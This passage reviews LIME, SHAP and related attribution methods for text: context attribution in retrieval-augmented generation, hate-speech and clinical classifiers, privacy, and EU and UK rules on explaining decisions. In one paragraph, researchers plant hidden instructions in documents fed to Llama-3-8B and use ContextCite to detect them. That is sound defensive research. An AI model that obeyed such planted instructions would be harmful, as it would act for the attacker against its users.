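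*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead builds its scores from the probabilities that a model gives each token. It covers eight models but only seven prompts, so it is too small to show which kind of score works best.

### Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. A user may then want to know which passage led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution and adapted LIME's approach to it.

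ContextCite divides the supplied material into sentences, and each sentence has an even chance of being removed from each altered prompt. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, the program reads off the probability p that the model would give the original statement, and fits

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of altered prompts needed grows roughly with k log d, so a long document needs few more than a short one. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for 98 sentences.

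Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every altered prompt the same weight, no matter how much text is missing. In tests on Llama-3-8B and other models, the sentences it identified had more influence on the output than those KernelSHAP identified, especially with few altered prompts. It also did better than using attention weights or removing one sentence at a time.

As with classifiers, removing whole sentences or documents avoids much of the damage done by removing words, and it leaves the question and the instructions complete. A model that works with search results also regularly receives different numbers of passages, so a shorter list is probably closer to its usual input than a sentence full of gaps. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words instead, the scores predicted the effect of new removals less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that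 words depend on one another more than sentences do. The result supports the case against word scores, although the team used a different dataset for the words.

ContextCite can also reveal unexpected influences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in documents, and for one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 cases. In another test, a model refused to summarize an article about a town, and they thought planted text was the cause. ContextCite gave the highest score to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the planted text.

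A passage can support a statement and still get a low score. Given an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama-3-8B correctly named his party, but no sentence in the article scored above 0.04. The model may have been able to answer without the article, or several sentences may have contained the answer, so that removing some of them made little difference. The scores can't show which explanation is right, but removing the entire article would.

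### Duplicate and dependent passages

Duplicate passages are a common problem because a search for one question tends to return similar documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that this makes it unrealistic to treat the documents as independent. The table shows two simple cases, where the output is 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 otherwise.

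| Two passages | Output with neither, one, both | Removing one at a time | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contain the full answer | 0, 1, 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each | −1 |
| Each contains half the answer | 0, 0, 1 | 1 each | 0.5 each | +1 |

When two passages duplicate each other, removing one at a time makes both look useless. Shapley values give them credit, but the same credit as two passages that are both necessary. Someone shortening the prompt could safely delete one of the duplicates but neither of the necessary passages. The interaction score distinguishes the two cases, and *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of slides, suggests such scores as a future direction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect ContextCite's linear surrogate to fail when many passages repeat the same information. They recommend keeping some altered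 prompts out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict the results for those prompts.

Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, accounts for sources that duplicate each other. A language model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources on a point is the highest rating in the group. If two sources rate 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source keeps the remaining 0.3, so they score 0.6 and 0.3. On one set of questions, MaxShapley closely matched human judgements of which sources were relevant, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens to do about as well. But because MaxShapley never removes a source from the search model's prompt, it doesn't show whether the model used that source. It measures whether the source supports the answer, which may be a fair basis for payment.

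Removing a sentence can also make a later pronoun refer to the wrong person. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the sentence "He sometimes visits San Francisco" comes after one about John living in Boston and one about Charlie living in New York. Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. Removing whole documents is less likely to cause this.

### Models that reason before answering

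Statements in an answer can depend on one another too. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the passage but may find no source for the second, because it keeps the first sentence in place and the model can work out the age from that.

The same problem could be much worse for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If a developer removes a passage from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the reasoning may already contain everything the model took from the passage. If the model reasons again for each altered prompt, the explanation accounts for this indirect influence, but every call takes much more computation. Naudot and colleagues describe this computation as an obstacle and suggest scoring the reasoning steps themselves.

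*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) argues that scores for tokens or passages don't show how the parts of an argument fit together. Yang instead has a model write its solution as steps that leave out intermediate results and the final answer. A second model, which never sees the question, then tries to reach the answer from those steps. On competition mathematics, GPT-5-nano solved 97.0% of the problems, and the steps alone led to the right answer for 93.0%. On questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 24.0% correctly, and the steps alone led to the right answer for only 10.5%.

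Yang still uses Shapley values, but applies them to recurring types of error and measures their effect on whether the model answers correctly. Scoring answers as right or wrong avoids having to compare texts, but it requires questions with known answers. The tests show that written steps can be enough to solve a problem, which is useful for checking the solution, but not that the model followed those steps. They also did not include LIME or SHAP, so how well either method explains a reasoning model remains largely untested.

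## Hate speech, medical notes and other sensitive text

Text is sensitive when its meaning depends heavily on context and a wrong explanation of a decision about it can harm someone. Hate speech and medical notes meet both conditions. A content moderator misled by an explanation may silence the person the rules should protect, and a misled doctor may overlook a symptom. Film reviews also depend on context, but a wrong explanation of a decision about one rarely harms anyone.

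### One slur, three uses

Suppose three people post the same slur. The first uses it to abuse a stranger. The second quotes it in a complaint about being abused. The third belongs to the group the slur targets and uses it with pride, which linguists call reclaiming the word. The probabilities below are invented, and each score is how much the classifier's output falls when the slur is removed.

| Use | Post | Probability "hateful" | Without the slur | Score for the slur |
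|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | "Go home, you [slur]." | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Quotation | "He called me a [slur] on the bus." | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Reclaimed | "Proud to be a [slur]." | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

All three scores are faithful, because this classifier reacts to the slur and ignores the words around it. But the slur justifies removing only the first post. The second post is a victim's complaint, and highlighting the slur makes deleting it look justified to a moderator.

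The classifier is at fault here. One that recognised quotations would give the second post a low probability, and "called" would probably get a negative score for lowering the output. An auditor could discover the problem by comparing all three explanations, but a moderator who saw only one could not. The reclaimed post is harder still because judging it depends on knowing who wrote it, and neither LIME nor SHAP can score information that the classifier never received.

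People also disagree about such posts. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the targeted communities to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators saw only the text, and said whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group and if its author did not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement never exceeded 0.25. The sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, but it shows that members of a targeted group can interpret the same post differently.

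Chance and colleagues then compared these judgements with scores from Perspective API, a service that rates comments for toxicity. No post containing one particular racial slur scored below 0.40. The average gap between a post's score and the share of annotators who would report it was 0.14 when they imagined the author as an outsider, and 0.42 when they imagined a member of the group. The service also gave high scores to a post that mimicked slur users in order to condemn them, and to one that used a British slang word for cigarettes.

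Other classifiers make similar mistakes. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, reports that two toxicity classifiers flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of its examples, all of them harmless. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an attempt to supply the missing context by estimating, from a post and its author's profile, whether the author was LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish posts, this did about as well as an ordinary BERT classifier. It would also require platforms to guess which of their users are LGBTQ+.

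### Necessary words and sufficient words

A high score for a word can mean that the classifier would change its answer without the word (necessity), or that the word alone is enough to produce the answer (sufficiency). *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) scores the two separately. In "I hate women", a good classifier should treat "women" as necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat "women" as sufficient, because mentioning women is harmless.

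Shapley values don't distinguish words that a classifier needs together from words that each trigger it alone, just as they didn't distinguish dependent passages in a prompt from duplicate ones. "Hate" and "women" would each get 0.5 whether the classifier needs both words or flags either one alone, although only the second classifier would flag a post about women's football.

To estimate a word's necessity, Balkır and colleagues replace it, often along with others, and measure how often the prediction changes. To estimate its sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others, and measure how far the output stays above its baseline. In a text of n words, a copy with k words replaced gets a weight proportional to 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency. The replacements come from a language model that the researchers trained only on harmless text. Otherwise the word "Muslims" might prompt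 it to write something hateful, which the classifier would correctly flag.

They tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets labelled either for hate or for abuse in general. The scores below are averages for the word "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences that the classifiers flagged correctly. The last column shows how often each classifier also flagged neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims.

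| Training data | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

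SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same score for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, yet one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores differed much more, at 0.82 and 0.41.

This shows what one score can hide, but SHAP was still somewhat informative. The researchers ran the same test for "women", giving 12 combinations of classifier and group. Across these, the correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged works out at 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. Twelve points from six classifiers are too few for a precise comparison. LIME's scores are also suspiciously close to zero. For the Davidson hate classifier, "Muslims" scored 0.89 with SHAP and −0.002 with LIME, so the low scores may come from a problem in how the researchers set up LIME rather than from the method itself.

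Necessity showed a different fault in the Founta abuse classifier. It had the lowest necessity for both groups, which suggests that its predictions depended little on who or what was under attack. The tests included sentences that abused objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The Founta classifier flagged 37% of these, and no other classifier flagged more than 14%.

### Exposing reliance on identity terms

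In hate speech detection, word scores have succeeded most clearly at finding predictions that depend on which group a comment mentions. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence by swapping the group, for instance from Muslim to Christian, and recording how much the classifier's output changed. They then checked whether the words naming the group in the original comment had larger scores when the output changed more.

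Word scores from the best methods generally did identify biased predictions. Removing one token at a time worked best for BERT classifiers, and methods based on the network's gradients worked best for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The word scores also did better than asking a language model to identify biased predictions. When asked, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions as biased, and those 86 depended less on the group than the rest.

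These results support attribution in general more than they support LIME or SHAP. Wang and colleagues tested KernelSHAP but did not name it among the best methods, and they did not test LIME. They do cite earlier studies in which LIME exposed a model's reliance on gendered words and SHAP exposed reliance on gender and race.

The word scores were not reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the groups in a sample of comments and measuring the change in the model's output predicted fairness better, and often took less computation. The study left out comments that used slurs against the groups, so it can't show whether word scores would help with quoted or reclaimed slurs.

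### Single trigger words

Some classifiers appear to react to one word in an otherwise harmless comment. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for such cases by explaining both correct and incorrect predictions. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, and tested it on 4,000 more. It classified 94% correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 92%, because only 316 of the test comments were toxic. RoBERTa missed 120 of those and wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments.

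They explained selected predictions with SHAP and with integrated gradients, a method that uses the network's internal gradients to trace the change from a blank input to the real one. In comments that RoBERTa correctly called toxic, SHAP highlighted explicit insults. In some comments that it wrongly flagged, SHAP put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term. One wrongly flagged comment was a sarcastic complaint that Hillary Clinton looked down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Integrated gradients spread the scores over more words, which captured more context but made the explanations harder to read. When RoBERTa missed a toxic comment, the scores were weak and scattered.

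Dhara and Sheth describe a trade-off between covering context and being clear, but their examples can't show which method was more faithful. If RoBERTa reacted to one word, SHAP's narrow explanation correctly identified the cause of the mistake. Dhara and Sheth discuss only a few cases and acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness.

Some insults contain no trigger word. *Offensive Language Detection Explained* (Risch, Ruff and Krestel) gives the example "she looks like a horse", where the offence lies in the comparison. The paper's explanations were more useful for the comment "Nobody got killed. Please tell me why you are an ignorant fool?" For one classifier, LIME highlighted "killed" as well as "fool". The program had shortened words to their stems, so the classifier received the same input for "killed" and "kill". A developer could use that explanation to find and fix the fault.

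Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, tested trigger words on a larger scale, using 7,000 Instagram comments and two classifiers built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They removed the words that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and measured the fall in F1, which combines the share of offensive comments a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Both classifiers started with an F1 of 0.79. The table gives the largest fall for each method, in hundredths.

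| Words removed | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top words | 39 | 37 |
| LIME's top words | 28 | 28 |
| Words that people had marked | 25 | 27 |
| Random words | 19 | 18 |
| Random words, except those people had marked | 14 | 15 |

The fairest comparison is between LIME and random words for the random forest, because both tests removed seven words per comment. Removing LIME's words caused a fall of 28, compared with 19 for random words, so LIME had found words that mattered to the classifier. SHAP's larger effect is harder to judge because its words were chosen by score and their number varied. With the random forest, SHAP selected about 12 words on average, and the comments average only 12 to 15. Carvalho and colleagues counted a comment as inoffensive if too few words remained to classify.

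These classifiers also ignore word order, so the broken grammar left by deleting words can't affect their predictions, as it might a transformer's. Carvalho and colleagues note that the dataset's creators had already tested transformers and found that the most accurate ones did not yield faithful explanations.

The study also compared the selected words with the ones people had marked. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap for XGBoost was 0.40 for LIME, 0.21 for random words and 0.12 for SHAP. SHAP's words matched people's choices least, even though they affected the classifier most. A moderator who judged explanations by common sense would probably reject the ones that best described the classifier. LIME-LLM's better results on hateful posts, reported earlier, measured only this kind of agreement with people.

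### Hospital discharge summaries

Medical notes are longer than most online comments and full of abbreviations, numbers and negations. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined how LIME handles such notes. They used 467 anonymised discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts longer texts, to predict whether each patient's hospital stay was longer than the median, then ran three demonstrations.

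In the first, they used LIME to explain 20 summaries and removed its top ten tokens from each, one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply with the first one or two removals, and after three or four it changed little. Removing random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. LIME had therefore found the few words that mattered most, but a doctor who read all ten would give too much weight to the others.

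The second demonstration pooled the 200 top tokens from these explanations. The most frequent included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. The researchers attribute these tokens' high scores to their frequency and position in the text. After they filtered out such tokens, the list included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder).

LIME's default of removing all occurrences of a word together may be a more specific cause, because it gives "and" credit for dozens of deletions at once and "cystoscopy" for perhaps one or two. Some of these tokens may also matter more than they appear to. "No" reverses the meaning of "no fever" or "no blood in urine". MIMIC-IV replaces names, dates and other personal details with underscores, so a high score for underscores could mean that the model had learned to use traces of the anonymisation, which would be a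 useful warning, like the message headers in the newsgroup example.

For the third demonstration, Miok and colleagues invented a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease who arrives with chest pain. LIME made 500 altered copies, and the model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy, which scored 0.778, began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain." The researchers call this a fundamental flaw because LIME learns from the model's confident predictions on garbled text.

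This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers don't report the model's score for the intact note, so we can't tell whether the model was more confident about the fragments than about the original. The note has 36 distinct words, and under LIME's default sampling about one copy in six loses six words or fewer, so some of the 86 could be nearly complete. Even the broken copy keeps "diabetes", "chronic disease", "pain" and "nitroglycerin", which might lead a doctor to expect a long stay too. The note was also unusual for this model, since it describes a suspected heart problem and the model had trained only on patients with kidney stones.

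The broken copy is missing 19 of the 36 words, so it counts nearly half as much as the original and would still influence the explanation.

The three demonstrations use 20 summaries, one invented note and one explanation method. Miok and colleagues also criticise SHAP, but they did not test it. They list instability as a problem, but they never repeat an explanation in the demonstrations. They also don't report how accurate the model was. If it predicted poorly after training on so few summaries, odd explanations might reflect a weak model rather than a fault in LIME. The study is a reason to check LIME carefully before using it on medical notes, but it can't show how often LIME fails on them.

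### Personal details in highlights and queries

An explanation of a medical note or a complaint can disclose personal information even if its scores are correct. The highlighted words come from the text, so they may include a surname, a rare illness or an employer's name. A hospital might restrict access to the full note but let the explanation appear on a dashboard, in a log or in an email.

The queries are a less obvious risk because, if an outside company hosts the model, the full text and LIME's thousands of altered copies all leave the hospital. The altered copies are not anonymous, since each word remains in about half of them and anyone who has several can piece the note together. Methods that fill gaps with a language model may also send the text to a second company. A hospital can avoid this by running every model on its own computers, or reduce the risk by removing names before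 it requests an explanation.

Scores can also leak information even when the text itself is hidden. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, review studies in which attackers reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values and inferred people's gender and race from explanations. In another study, gradient-based explanations revealed whether a particular record was in the training data, while LIME was more resistant. Most of this research used tables and images, and few studies have examined how much word scores reveal about a text.

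Dhaini and colleagues instead tested differential privacy as a possible protection. It adds random noise so that nobody can confidently trace an output back to a particular input. They used three such methods to rewrite film reviews, news articles and customer reviews, trained five models of the BERT family on the rewritten texts, and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods. They combined accuracy and faithfulness into one score from 0 to 1. In the figures below, faithfulness counts for three quarters of that score.

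| Text used for LIME | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.573 | 0.780 |
| Rewritten by DP-BART, strictest setting | 0.214 | 0.338 |
| Rewritten by TEM, loosest setting | 0.430 | 0.882 |

Strict privacy generally made the scores much worse, but scores for news articles sometimes improved after rewriting. A news article usually contains several words that reveal its topic, so losing a few may not hide the topic. LIME and SHAP generally scored higher than the gradient methods.

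None of the three datasets was medical, and the same protection could be risky for a patient's note. TEM replaces words with others of similar meaning, so it could swap the name of one illness for another. The explanation would then describe the rewritten note, and a doctor could not safely apply it to the patient.

### Patterns across thousands of comments

Word scores may be more useful when researchers study many texts together and no decision about a person depends on any one explanation. In *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) used them this way to study intergroup bias, the tendency to speak better of one's own group than others. They collected 23,801 comments that American football fans posted during games and trained a small network to estimate from each comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment. The game influences the comments, not the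 reverse, but the network only needs a correlation between them.

They then scored the words with LIME, with Shapley values and by removing one word at a time, and kept only words that appeared often enough. Predictably, "terrible" and "worst" were associated with losing. Fans of winning teams tended to name actions, such as "catch", "drive" and "kick", and LIME also linked "announcers" and "commentators" with winning. Kaeberlein and Alikhani read the comments and concluded that fans whose team is doing well become defensive about criticism from outside. Grouping words into phrases explained some of the single-word scores. For example, "game" scored −0.006, while "bad game" scored −0.022.

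They argue that attribution can therefore help to study reactions, not just causes. The case for wider use is reasonable, because random errors in individual explanations tend to cancel out over many comments, and researchers can check a surprising result by rereading the comments. But systematic errors do not cancel out, and the quality of the scores is limited by the quality of the network. The network's mean squared error was 0.074. If the true chances of winning were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.083, so the network may have learned little. Counting the words that fans use when winning and losing might have revealed many of the same patterns.

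The findings about bias are weaker still, because GPT-4o labeled which team each comment referred to, and an earlier study had measured its F1 on this task at only about 65 out of 100. Kaeberlein and Alikhani warn that their approach could encourage companies to use flawed systems for tasks such as moderation. A pattern that holds across thousands of comments would not justify a moderator removing any particular one.

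## Official guidance and when to avoid the two methods

People may have a legal right to an explanation when a platform removes their post or a computer rejects their loan application. LIME and SHAP are an obvious way to produce one. UK and EU regulators mention both by name, but very little of their advice is about text.

### What regulators advise

The most detailed advice is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, joint guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for AI, The Alan Turing Institute. According to its main page, the guidance was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, so the details may change.

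*Annexe 3* of the ICO's guidance lists the limits of each method. For LIME, it is still unclear how to define the neighbourhood of a prediction, meaning which altered inputs count as close to the original. A small change in the definition can produce a very different explanation. SHAP needs a lot of computation and assumes that features are independent. The ICO says it replaces a left-out feature with a randomly chosen value, which ignores any link between that feature and the others.

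The criticism of LIME applies directly to text, because word scores can depend heavily on the kernel width. The criticism of SHAP applies more to tables than to text, because the SHAP package usually inserts a mask symbol into text rather than a random value.

The ICO's *Task 3*, the part of the guidance about choosing a model, comes closest to a warning about text. It classes social media text as "unconventional data", which can raise the same problems of bias as data about people's background and behaviour. An organisation that uses such text to support decisions about individuals should choose a transparent model over a black box and be able to state what the text is supposed to indicate about a person. This advice is about the classifier rather than the explanation method, but an organisation that followed it would have little need for LIME or SHAP.

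For organisations that use a black box, the ICO warns that relying too heavily on supplementary tools may be misleading. It tells them to ask whether methods such as LIME and SHAP are reliable enough for their system. It gives little guidance on how to judge this, although the annexe recommends R² as a measure of how well a surrogate fits.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more favourable to the two methods. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) tells those institutions to consider LIME or SHAP when a system is hard to explain. It recommends both again to stop analysts from misreading a model's output. Its example is a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, where LIME draws a heatmap of the areas the network relied on. The passages that name the two methods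 give no separate advice for text.

The evidence on images also doesn't justify the optimism of the X-ray example. Jain and colleagues found that LIME ranked image patches no better than a random ranking did for ResNet-50, a network of the same general type. The EDPS adds that explainability alone doesn't satisfy the duty to inform people. Bernardo (2023), a member of its staff, was blunter in an earlier set of slides, *Explainable artificial intelligence*, and followed a slide on LIME with one titled "Post hoc explanations: not a silver bullet". Post hoc explanations are made after the fact for a model that people can't understand directly.

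### Who advises against them

None of these official documents warns against using LIME or SHAP on sensitive text. That advice comes from researchers and practitioners. For example, Miok and colleagues warn about using the methods on medical notes, and Schoenegger and colleagues warn about showing word scores to untrained readers.

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) make the broadest objection in *Explainable AI Policy*, a policy paper from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). They argue that post hoc explanations should be a last resort, if tolerated at all, in areas such as policing, finance and health care, and they want governments to define "no-go" zones for these methods. They are less worried about web searches or online advertising.

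One reason Witzel and colleagues give is that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model and can change considerably with slightly different data. Another is that SHAP divides credit among similar features. If hundreds of related features each get a small score, a reader may overlook their combined contribution. This matters for text because a writer can express the same complaint with "terrible", "awful" and "dreadful" in one paragraph. Witzel and colleagues also cite Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, for the view that such methods can't be the only guarantee that a high-stakes model is fair.

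The CIGI paper recommends replacing LIME and SHAP with a technique from PolyML, a company that all three of its authors help to run. The technique selects a few features, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. That could work for loans, but seven words seem too few to separate hate speech from a complaint about it. The paper also leaves out generative AI. Its criticism of LIME and SHAP agrees with much of the independent evidence, but its case for the replacement needs support from someone without a stake in the technique.

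*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes research in which lawyers saw passages of text with the most influential fragments highlighted, using methods including LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the highlights. Górski concludes that people affected by a decision need a justification, which connects the facts of their case to the rules, and that numerical weights don't provide one.

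### Reasons for removing a post

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement should help the user understand the decision and perhaps challenge it. The Act's text, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48) — Due Diligence obligations*, requires the statement to give the facts behind the decision and, where relevant, describe the use of automated tools.

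The statement also has to connect the post to a rule, a point the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte makes in its complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025). If a platform calls a post illegal, it must name the legal ground and explain why the post falls under it. The form platforms use to file their statements, set out in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, has separate fields for the facts, the ground and the explanation.

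Suppose a platform deletes the post "He called me a [slur] on the bus" and sends the author a chart in which the slur scores 0.80. The chart helps with the facts by showing which word influenced the classifier, but it doesn't include the rule the platform applied or explain why a victim's quotation would break it. A list of weighted words could therefore accompany a statement of reasons but couldn't replace it. A moderator who had to write that explanation would probably notice that the decision was wrong.

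### Information about automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and contest the decision. As Górski explains, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a text classifier whose flags staff almost always follow.

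The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the content of the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the facts. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. However, according to the Austrian court that handled the dispute, the information the company later gave her showed very good credit standing.

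The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form concise and clear enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. A company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If it considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

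A short list of words and scores is concise, but it can fail the other parts of this standard. In the invented "not bad" review, "bad" scores zero although deleting it would halve the output. Someone who read the score as the effect of changing the word would get the wrong answer to the question the court suggested companies could address. A surrogate that fits poorly also doesn't describe what the classifier "actually applied", and a list that changes when someone reruns the program is a weak basis for an appeal.

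Weights can have legal value. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted the disclosure of overall weights, which describe how a system treats all cases, whereas LIME and SHAP provide weights for one case. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling concerned credit, not free text, so applying it to word scores is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the court tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the same point, that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to object.

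The EU's AI Act also gives people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Word scores don't show the system's role, such as whether an official read the text or just accepted the classifier's label.

### When to avoid LIME and SHAP on text

Because of these legal duties, an organisation should not give the scores as its reason to an affected person. This holds even when the scores are faithful, because the person needs to know which rule applied and what would have changed the outcome. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns more generally that unfaithful or irrelevant explanations can create substantial risks.

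LIME and SHAP are also a poor choice when the correct label depends on negation, quotation or the speaker's identity. A method that scores interactions between words can help with negation, but no method can score the speaker's identity if the classifier never received it.

Long texts are another reason to avoid word scores. KernelSHAP's rankings were already unstable on restaurant reviews, and a discharge summary or a legal complaint can be many times longer. SHAP's partition explainer avoids the random variation, but its query limit leaves more tokens without their own scores when the text is long. There is no exact cutoff length, but scoring whole sentences is usually a better starting point for a text longer than a few sentences.

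The most dangerous use of LIME and SHAP may be treating a missing highlight as proof that a model is unbiased. Suppose a company screens job applications with a classifier that lowers the score of any applicant it identifies as a woman by 0.20. One application contains ten clues, including a first name, a women's football club and a period of maternity leave, and any one of them is enough to trigger the penalty.

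| Method | Score for each clue | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one clue at a time | 0 | the clues have no effect |
| Shapley values | −0.02 | each clue hardly matters |
| Removing all ten clues together | −0.20 for the group | the application loses 0.20 because of them |

The Shapley values are correct and add up to the full penalty, but a chart of the ten largest scores might not include any of the clues. An auditor who wants to rule out bias has to test for it directly, for instance by changing every clue to its male equivalent and comparing the outputs.

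### Uses that remain reasonable

LIME and SHAP can still suggest which words to investigate, provided that someone checks the suggestion with a separate test. For example, LIME highlighted "Posting" when explaining the newsgroup classifier. A developer could then delete all the message headers, rerun the classifier and measure how much accuracy it lost. If the highlight had been wrong, the test would have taken a little time and harmed nobody.

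The same applies to finding out whether a classifier relies on identity terms. If "Muslim" scores highly in several flagged comments, an auditor can replace it with "Christian" in hundreds of others and measure the change. The scores are also safer with a short text and a classifier that just adds up the effects of its words, because the theory covers this case. Researchers can use them to look for patterns across thousands of texts, as long as they reread some of the texts before believing the pattern.

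### A check to run first

Four tests can expose the most common faults in an explanation of a text before anyone relies on it. Any pass mark is a matter of judgement, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

1. Repeat the explanation with about ten new random seeds, and count how often each word ranks in the top five. A word that appears there in only six runs should not be presented as a settled finding.
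2. Report the surrogate's fit. LIME calculates R² on the same altered texts that it used to fit the surrogate, so a more demanding figure comes from new ones. SHAP's partition explainer fits no surrogate, but an analyst can add the baseline to the scores of the words that remain in an altered text and compare the sum with the classifier's output.
3. Change the removal rule, for example from deletion to a mask symbol. If the top words change, the explanation depends on a setting that most readers will never hear about.
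4. Rewrite the text fluently without the top words, and send the new versions to the classifier. Rewrite some low-ranked words too, because an explanation can also fail by overlooking a word that matters.

The fourth test works best with two kinds of rewrite. "The drug did not cause harm" could become "The drug was harmless", which keeps the meaning without using "not", or "The drug did cause harm", which reverses it. A classifier that handles the negation correctly should give the first rewrite the same label as the original and the second a different one. If the label changes for both, the classifier's output may depend on the word "not" itself or on "harmless", and a further rewrite can show which.

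These tests measure whether an explanation is stable and faithful, not whether the decision is right. The explanation of the victim's post about the bus could pass all four. The slur would rank first in every run and under either removal rule. R² would be close to 1, since only one word matters to this classifier, and replacing the slur with "name" would lower the output as predicted. The explanation would accurately describe a bad decision, so the platform couldn't use it to justify deleting the post.

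### Alternatives and their limits

One alternative is a model that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a logistic regression with a fixed weight for each word. The explanation is exact because the model uses those same rules or weights to make its predictions. The ICO argues that such models can perform very well and recommends them for sensitive settings. It accepts that the best systems for images, speech and video are likely to be opaque, but it doesn't list text among them.

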